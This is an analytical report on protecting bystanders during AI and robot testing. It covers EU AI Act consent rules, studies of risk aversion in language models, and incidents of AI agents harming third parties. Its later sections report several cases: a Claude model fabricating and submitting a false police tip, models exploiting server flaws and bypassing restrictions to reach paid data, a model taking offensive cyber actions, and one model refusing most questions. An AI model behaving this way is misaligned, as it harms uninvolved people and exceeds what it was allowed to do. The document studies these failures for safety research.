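**Shared data.** Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies give the public something back by sharing test data through a trusted body, including detailed records of crashes, near-crashes and moments when the software hands over control. They connect this to three principles of American research ethics. Authorities that receive the data can make an informed decision on the community's behalf. Companies can avoid dangers that a competitor has already found, so people at a dangerous junction don't face a new set of near misses each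 time another company discovers it. The public also gets some benefit while it bears the risk.

The safety argument is the strongest of these. The American regulator of medical devices already publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, which competitors can read. Shared data is weaker as compensation, because most of its value goes to other companies and to people who use the roads later. Sharing could also create a new consent problem, since cameras record pedestrians who have not agreed to being recorded either. Goedicke and colleagues call data sharing an imperfect proxy for consent.

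These measures work better together. A city could license a trial on condition that the company shares its data, compensates anyone it injures, and consults the people who live and work along the route. A pedestrian would still not have consented, but she would have more protection than a volunteer gets from signing a consent form without reading it.

### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has its own consent rules for testing outside the laboratory. Article 60 covers high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who qualifies for benefits or helps manage road traffic. A company may test such a system on real people before release if the national authority approves its test plan. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.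 A test may last up to six months and may be extended once, for up to six more.

The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is possible when the system rejects a job application but not when it causes a collision.

Article 61 requires the company to obtain freely given consent from the subjects before they take part. It must tell them clearly:

- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause
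- how it will be carried out and how long their part will last
- that they may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it
- how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's identification number and whom to contact

The consent must be dated and documented, and the subject gets a copy. Someone who withdraws can have her personal data deleted. The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement. The police may run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects and their data is deleted afterwards.

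The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test, but does not specify whether a passer-by participates. If passers-by count, a company would need consent from each of them and could hardly test on a crowded street. Excluding them better fits the ordinary meaning of "participates", but is hard to square with the police exception. Someone whose face a camera scans in a crowd has not chosen to take part, yet the exception would be largely unnecessary if such people were not subjects. One way to reconcile the two is to count a person as a subject when the system makes a decision about her. This would cover the person scanned, but not someone a machine knocked over without making a decision about her.

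Such a bystander still gets some protection. The company must report any serious incident, which includes death or serious harm to any person's health, and must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test. It is also liable under ordinary law for damage the test causes.

Most robots and cars fall outside Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act, because the Act covers machinery and vehicles in a separate annex on regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed opening Article 60 to more of these products and creating a separate arrangement for vehicles. On the Act's original timetable, Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments proposed by the Commission, and negotiated by the Parliament and the member states in 2026, aimed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems rather than these two articles.

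### Experiments that nobody announces

Online services can experiment on people much more cheaply than robot companies can. In a study of 689,003 users published in 2014, Facebook showed some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones to find out whether moods spread. As Millar and Heppner recount, the researchers argued that users had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they opened their accounts.

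*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) examines systems that choose their own experiments. Like a reinforcement learning agent, such a program explores by trying different options on different users. Bird and colleagues warned that some common safeguards might not work well for it. For example, an ethics board reviews a plan, but a program that picks its next trial from the results of the last one has no fixed plan to submit.

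The people affected may not be users. If a navigation app sends one driver in a hundred down an untried street to learn how fast it is, the children who play there are also subjects of the experiment.

The rules have changed only a little since then. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain how they rank content and to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, but neither duty requires them to tell users that they are in an experiment. An American bill introduced in 2019, the DETOUR Act, would have required large platforms to obtain informed consent for behavioural experiments, but Congress did not pass it. Academic review does not always prevent secrecy either. In 2025, the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months to see whether they changed people's minds.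 A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

Another option for a program that designs its own trials is to build trial rules into it. *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance* (Åslund and Lomuscio, 2024) does this for reinforcement learning. Its model treats each person as a separate "cell" and sorts the cells into classes, such as people who have consented or people who are pregnant. Regulators, who may be agencies or individuals, report whether a person's condition is safe or unsafe, or stay silent. The rules can specify how long to wait for side effects, how many people may suffer them, and which classes a limit applies to. A designer could allow a few side effects among volunteers and hardly any among people who have not consented.

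The agent starts from a policy known to be safe and changes it only when the new version passes a check against the rules. Åslund and Lomuscio prove that the agent follows the rules with high probability throughout learning, but this makes it learn more slowly at first. They acknowledge that no rule can guarantee complete safety and still allow learning.

The proof assumes that what the agent does to one person does not affect anyone else, so it leaves out many bystanders. The assumption normally holds for a pill, which affects only the patient who takes it. It fails in HIV trials whenever a participant infects a partner. It also fails when a robot swerves around a tester who has signed a consent form and hits a bystander who has not.

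## Whether an agent trained to be cautious for itself protects bystanders

Consent rules, force limits and cost functions protect a bystander only if somebody thought of her in advance. Protecting bystanders would be much simpler if a robot that had learned to avoid harm to itself also avoided harming others. Owners already have good reason to record their own breakages, so protecting pedestrians would take no extra effort. This would depend on trained caution, a disposition to avoid risk, which an agent acquires from costs, penalties or examples in training. There is little evidence about how far such caution generalizes, and most of it comes from language models choosing between gambles.

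### A rule that applies whatever the robot is building

Ray and colleagues hoped for a related kind of transfer when they introduced Safety Gym. Critics say that constraints only move the problem, because a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward. Ray and colleagues replied in part that a machine can learn cost functions from human judgements, and that these should be easier to reuse than learned rewards. A reward for assembling widgets may be useless for assembling "doodads", but "do not physically strike a human" is relevant to both jobs.

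This is a conjecture, supported by an argument but no experiment. The argument is that dividing instructions into things to do and things to avoid narrows what a learning algorithm has to search through, and algorithms that exploit such structure usually need less data.

The conjecture is plausible, but it concerns a rule that is already about people and only has to generalize to a new task. A robot that learns from repair bills learns a rule about damage to itself. To protect a pedestrian, that rule would have to generalize from damage to the robot to harm to people, which is a much bigger step.

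### What damage to itself teaches a robot

Hitting a wall hurts a robot, while hitting a child may not. The contact formula from the industrial robot specification shows why. At speed v, the force of an impact is roughly

F = v × √(μk)

where μ combines the two masses, as before, and k is the stiffness of whatever gives way. Suppose that a 30-kilogram delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, that its casing cracks at 500 newtons, and that training records a cost only when the casing cracks. The stiffness for the wall is invented, and the one for the child is the standard figure for an adult's abdomen.

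| | Wall | Child weighing 20 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Combined mass μ | 30 kg | 12 kg |
| Stiffness k | 100,000 N/m | 10,000 N/m |
| Force of the impact | 1,732 N | 346 N |
| Cost recorded in training | 1 | 0 |

The impact with the child is well above the 220-newton limit for an adult's abdomen, yet the robot incurs no penalty for it. The robot can hit a child at up to 1.4 metres per second without being damaged, but it has to slow to about 0.3 metres per second when it might touch a wall. On a narrow pavement with a wall on one side and a child on the other, a robot trained on these penalties would keep away from the wall.

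An agent that learns to avoid damage to itself also learns some habits that protect other people. A robot that slows down on wet ground to avoid tipping over will also hit people less hard. A robot whose sensors cannot tell a child from a bollard will avoid both. But exploration removes this second kind of protection, because with better sensors and more practice the robot would learn that hitting a bollard cracks its casing and hitting a child does not.

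An agent that has learned to avoid cracking its own casing would need a general concept of harm to also avoid bruising a child. A small network trained from scratch on repair bills has no way to learn that concept. Language models have learned from a great deal of text about people getting hurt, so training one to be careful in one respect might change how it behaves in others. They are therefore a more promising place to look for transfer.

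### Training language models to refuse long shots

The main argument for training caution into language models comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They imagine an AI system that wants resources, such as money and computing power, and has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of everything. If it values every unit of resources equally, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. If each extra unit is worth less to it than the last, it is risk-averse and would accept a modest payment instead of the gamble. Its caution about its own resources is therefore supposed to protect everybody else.

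Nobody can safely rehearse such a choice, so the caution would have to come from training on small gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it carries over to enormous ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safer option in about 2 per cent of the largest gambles. The rate after training depended on the method:

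| Method | What it does | Safer option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model copies worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions where the best options are equally good | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |

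This is substantial transfer across stakes, but the best models still took the long shot about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not consider that reliable enough for a failsafe. They saw similar effects in four other models.

For bystanders, it matters more whether an agent's caution transfers from itself to other people than whether it transfers from one kind of stake to another. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that a model's caution with its own money partly carried over to GPU-hours (time on the chips that run AI), lives saved, and a user's money. In the last two cases, the model's caution could benefit someone else.

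### A cautious character for four models

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, give exact rates for these goods. They use the same definition of the right amount of caution as Zhang and colleagues, called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. An agent with this attitude values a change of x dollars in its own wealth at

u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01

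and chooses the option with the highest average u. A sure $40 is worth −0.67 to it. A coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth 0.5 × (−0.37) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.68, so it takes the $40, although the flip would pay $50 on average. It isn't timid, however, and prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5. Because u never rises above zero, very large prizes add almost nothing. The agent would take a sure $70 over an even chance of any sum whatever.

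Dhoot and colleagues instilled this attitude by character training, which describes what sort of agent the model is and lets it work out the consequences:

1. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control".
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its instructions. Another copy, the student, did not.
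3. The student responded to 960 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one that pays 20 per cent more.
4. Training moved the student's choice of words towards what the teacher would have written.

They did this with 12 versions of the constitution on each of four models, then tested the students on menus of gambles, a format that had not appeared in the dilemmas. The table shows how often each model chose as a CARA agent would, before and after training, with the constitution that worked best when the model's own money was at stake.

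| Model | Own money | Own GPU-hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% → 85.6% | 18.7% → 75.2% | 16.0% → 32.0% | 23.3% → 57.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% → 90.5% | 23.3% → 81.3% | 14.7% → 14.7% | 21.3% → 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% → 53.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% | 39.3% → 32.7% | 45.3% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% → 39.3% | 28.8% → 43.3% | 28.4% → 28.0% | 32.4% → 40.0% |

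Each rate for the last three goods comes from at most 200 questions, so a change of a few points could be chance. The most striking case is the larger Gemma model, which became far more careful with its own money and computing time but no more careful with other people's lives.

### What the constitution told the models to do

Gemma-4-31B may have learned this behavior from its constitution, which describes something close to it, so the result doesn't establish that caution learned for oneself does not extend to others. The constitution names compute alongside money as a resource to be careful with. It also contains the sentence "My caution applies to my own resources, not everyone else's" and an instruction to follow a user's wishes if the user wants to gamble.

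The methods of Zhang and colleagues are a useful comparison because their training examples show careful choices without limiting them to the model's own resources. Dhoot and colleagues reran those methods on the same four models. After tie training, Gemma-4-31B made the cautious choice with a user's money 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.0 per cent after character training. For lives the rate was 34.7 per cent, up from 14.7. The smaller Gemma model reached 78.0 per cent for a user's money and 51.3 per cent for lives. Caution can evidently extend from the agent to other people when training does not restrict it to the agent.

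The caution spread least to lives, though. In all eight runs of supervised fine-tuning and tie training, the rate for lives was lower than the rates for GPU-hours and a user's money. Neither method produced much caution of any kind on Qwen3.8-27B.

Part of the spread may come from the form of the questions. These tests replace dollars with lives but keep the same list of options and probabilities, so a model that has learned to pick the surer option will seem to care about whatever is at stake. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list and asked how much of a budget to put into a gamble, models trained on worked answers often committed all of it. The character-trained Qwen models did much better on such unfamiliar formats.

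### Saving people for certain and harming them for certain

The questions about lives concern people the agent might rescue. None of the options endangers anyone, so even perfect transfer would not show that the agent avoids hurting bystanders.

It is also unclear whether the cautious answer is the right one. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* offers a choice between a 99 per cent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average, 12 against 9.9, but plenty of thoughtful people would choose the first. The CARA formula implies much stronger caution. With α at 0.01 per life, the agent would save 70 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving a million, and the thousandth person saved would count for about 1/22,000 as much as the first. A model that scores poorly on these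 questions may be treating every life as equally important, in which case it is good that Gemma-4-31B didn't change.

The formula gives odd results for injuries too. Suppose an agent applies it to the number of people injured, and must choose between injuring 10 people for certain and a 5 per cent chance of injuring 150, which is 7.5 people on average. The first option scores −e^0.1 = −1.11 and the second scores −(0.05 × e^1.5 + 0.95) = −1.17, so the agent injures the 10. A risk-averse agent favours predictable harm, and may therefore injure more people on average.

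In these studies, though, the x in the formula stands for the agent's own resources, and the formula leaves out injuries to anyone else. Suppose a company's dispatch software can send a robot through a crowded market and earn a sure $40, or send it down an empty side street that is closed half the time, earning $100 if the street is open and nothing if it is closed. A risk-neutral agent chooses the side street, which earns $50 on average. The CARA agent sends the robot through the crowd. Caution protects other people in Thornley and MacAskill's scenario because harming them is a gamble that is unlikely to succeed, but it makes harm more likely in the market because the option with the sure payoff is the one that puts bystanders at risk.

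A proper test would train an agent only on losses to itself, then give it choices in which someone else may get hurt. In half of these choices, the danger to others would come from the option that is safe for the agent, and in the rest from the option that is risky for it. Comparison with an untrained control agent would show whether the caution made any difference. The same test could use a simulated robot that is penalized for cracking its casing during training and then placed among soft-bodied pedestrians. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dhoot and colleagues ran such an experiment, and possibly nobody has.

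### Impatience and excessive caution

Character training also changed attitudes that Dhoot and colleagues had not targeted. The most consistent change was a stronger preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Averaged over the 12 constitutions, the share of impatient answers rose from 7 to 26 per cent on Gemma-4-31B and from 33 to 72 per cent on Qwen3.8-27B.

Some of this comes from the training method rather than the caution. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained each model to resemble the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, a character with no views on risk. This training alone raised the Qwen model's impatience to 53 per cent. It had no such effect on the larger Gemma model, so the caution itself seems responsible there.

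A cautious agent could still be bad for bystanders if it is impatient. The pavement robot with a discount factor of 0.99 preferred a one-in-four chance of hitting a pedestrian to a ten-second wait, and heavier discounting would make waiting even less attractive. However, a language model's answers to a questionnaire are very different from a robot's discount factor.

The larger Gemma model could also become too cautious. With its best constitution, it turned down all 64 favourable bets in one test and never gambled any of its budget in another. A delivery robot this cautious might never leave the depot, which would keep pedestrians safe only until its owner trained it to be less cautious.

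Dhoot and colleagues found smaller or less consistent changes in the wish for power and for survival, and hardly any loss of general ability.

### Whose tokens the model is playing for

Models also have attitudes to risk that nobody deliberately trained into them. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured these in nine models. In one experiment they offered each model a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, or a sure number of tokens, and looked for the sure amount at which the model stopped gambling. A model that only compares averages scores about 9.5, because the sure amount rises in whole tokens. A lower score means more caution. The tokens went to the model itself, to a human or to another AI, with these results for five of the models:

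| Model | Own tokens | A human's tokens | Another AI's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious with a human's tokens, which is reassuring for users. But a model's caution with its own resources is a poor guide to its caution with anyone else's. For example, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same score for themselves but treat a human's tokens quite differently. The human in this experiment gets the prize if the gamble succeeds, whereas a bystander would get only the risk.

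Four of the models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. To avoid a gamble, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 5 per cent less than the average payout at $10, and about 15 per cent less at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8, while two smaller open models hardly changed. Tests with small sums would therefore underestimate how cautious the four larger models are with large ones, which is a safer error than overestimating it.

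Newer models increasingly treat a decision as pure arithmetic, which is a more worrying trend for bystanders. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models read the explanations that models gave for their choices. When GPT models chose the higher average payout, the share of explanations that ignored the described situation entirely rose from 35 per cent for the older model to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. Such a model will probably overlook a passer-by who is not included in the numbers, as a robot does when its reward has no term for her.

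Claude Opus 5 was an exception. In one scenario it managed a pension fund for schoolteachers and refused a gamble with a higher average return. One reason it gave was that the teachers had not agreed to the risk and would suffer any losses. This reason is nearly the same as the moral argument for giving bystanders extra weight, but Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its choice.

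Refusing to choose is not a dependable form of caution either. Claude Opus 5.5 declined so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. When they asked how much independence an AI should have, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the sure option came first.

These gambles all had even odds, but most accidents are unlikely on any one occasion. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts.

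### Agents that harm strangers while doing a job

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several unintended actions by Claude models that their developer, Anthropic, disclosed in October 2026. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending information to the police. The model made up a tip and submitted it.

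The police treated the message as spam and did not investigate it, so the actual harm was small. The police had to deal with a false report, and the victim's relatives could have been harmed too. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The police also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Neither the police nor the relatives had any part in the test, and Anthropic gained whatever was learned from it.

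Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but according to the company's report, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A list of prohibitions, like a cost function, fails when it leaves out a harm. The ban on destructive submissions arguably covered a false tip, but to recognize that, the model would have had to consider the people who would receive it.

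Bot Mutiny reports other incidents in which Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach paid data, harming the people who run the servers and sell the data. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Like putting a robot in an enclosure, this protects outsiders without relying on the model's caution.

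Better information about the danger might not have been enough. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one exercise to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and took offensive actions anyway. Anthropic adds that such actions are unlikely in ordinary use, that the models in these incidents sometimes tried to stop, and that they pursued only the exercise they had been given. That last point makes little difference to the owner of a system under attack.

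*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) is an early test for this pattern. It looks for "harmful success", in which a coding agent does what a user asked and causes harm along the way. One model proposes an innocent task with two automatic checks, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for whether it did the harm. The agent attempts the task, and the search looks for tasks on which it both succeeds and does harm. Another model judges whether the result makes sense. Because the method searches for harmful cases, it can show which harms occur but not how common they are in everyday work.

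The test is useful to third parties because it checks for harm separately from task completion. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared server and it deletes another team's files. The user gets the space and has no reason to complain, so the agent would get a perfect score for task completion.

*SEAM* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The instructions are harmless, but the tasks involve everyday dangers to people, such as allergies, clashing medicines and hazards to children. The agent can recognise each danger only by combining two facts that are innocent on their own, such as a guest's nut allergy on one screen and a menu on another. The result, according to the paper's subtitle, is that agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway". Making such an agent more careful with its own money would not obviously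 help the guest, since the agent loses nothing by ordering the wrong meal.
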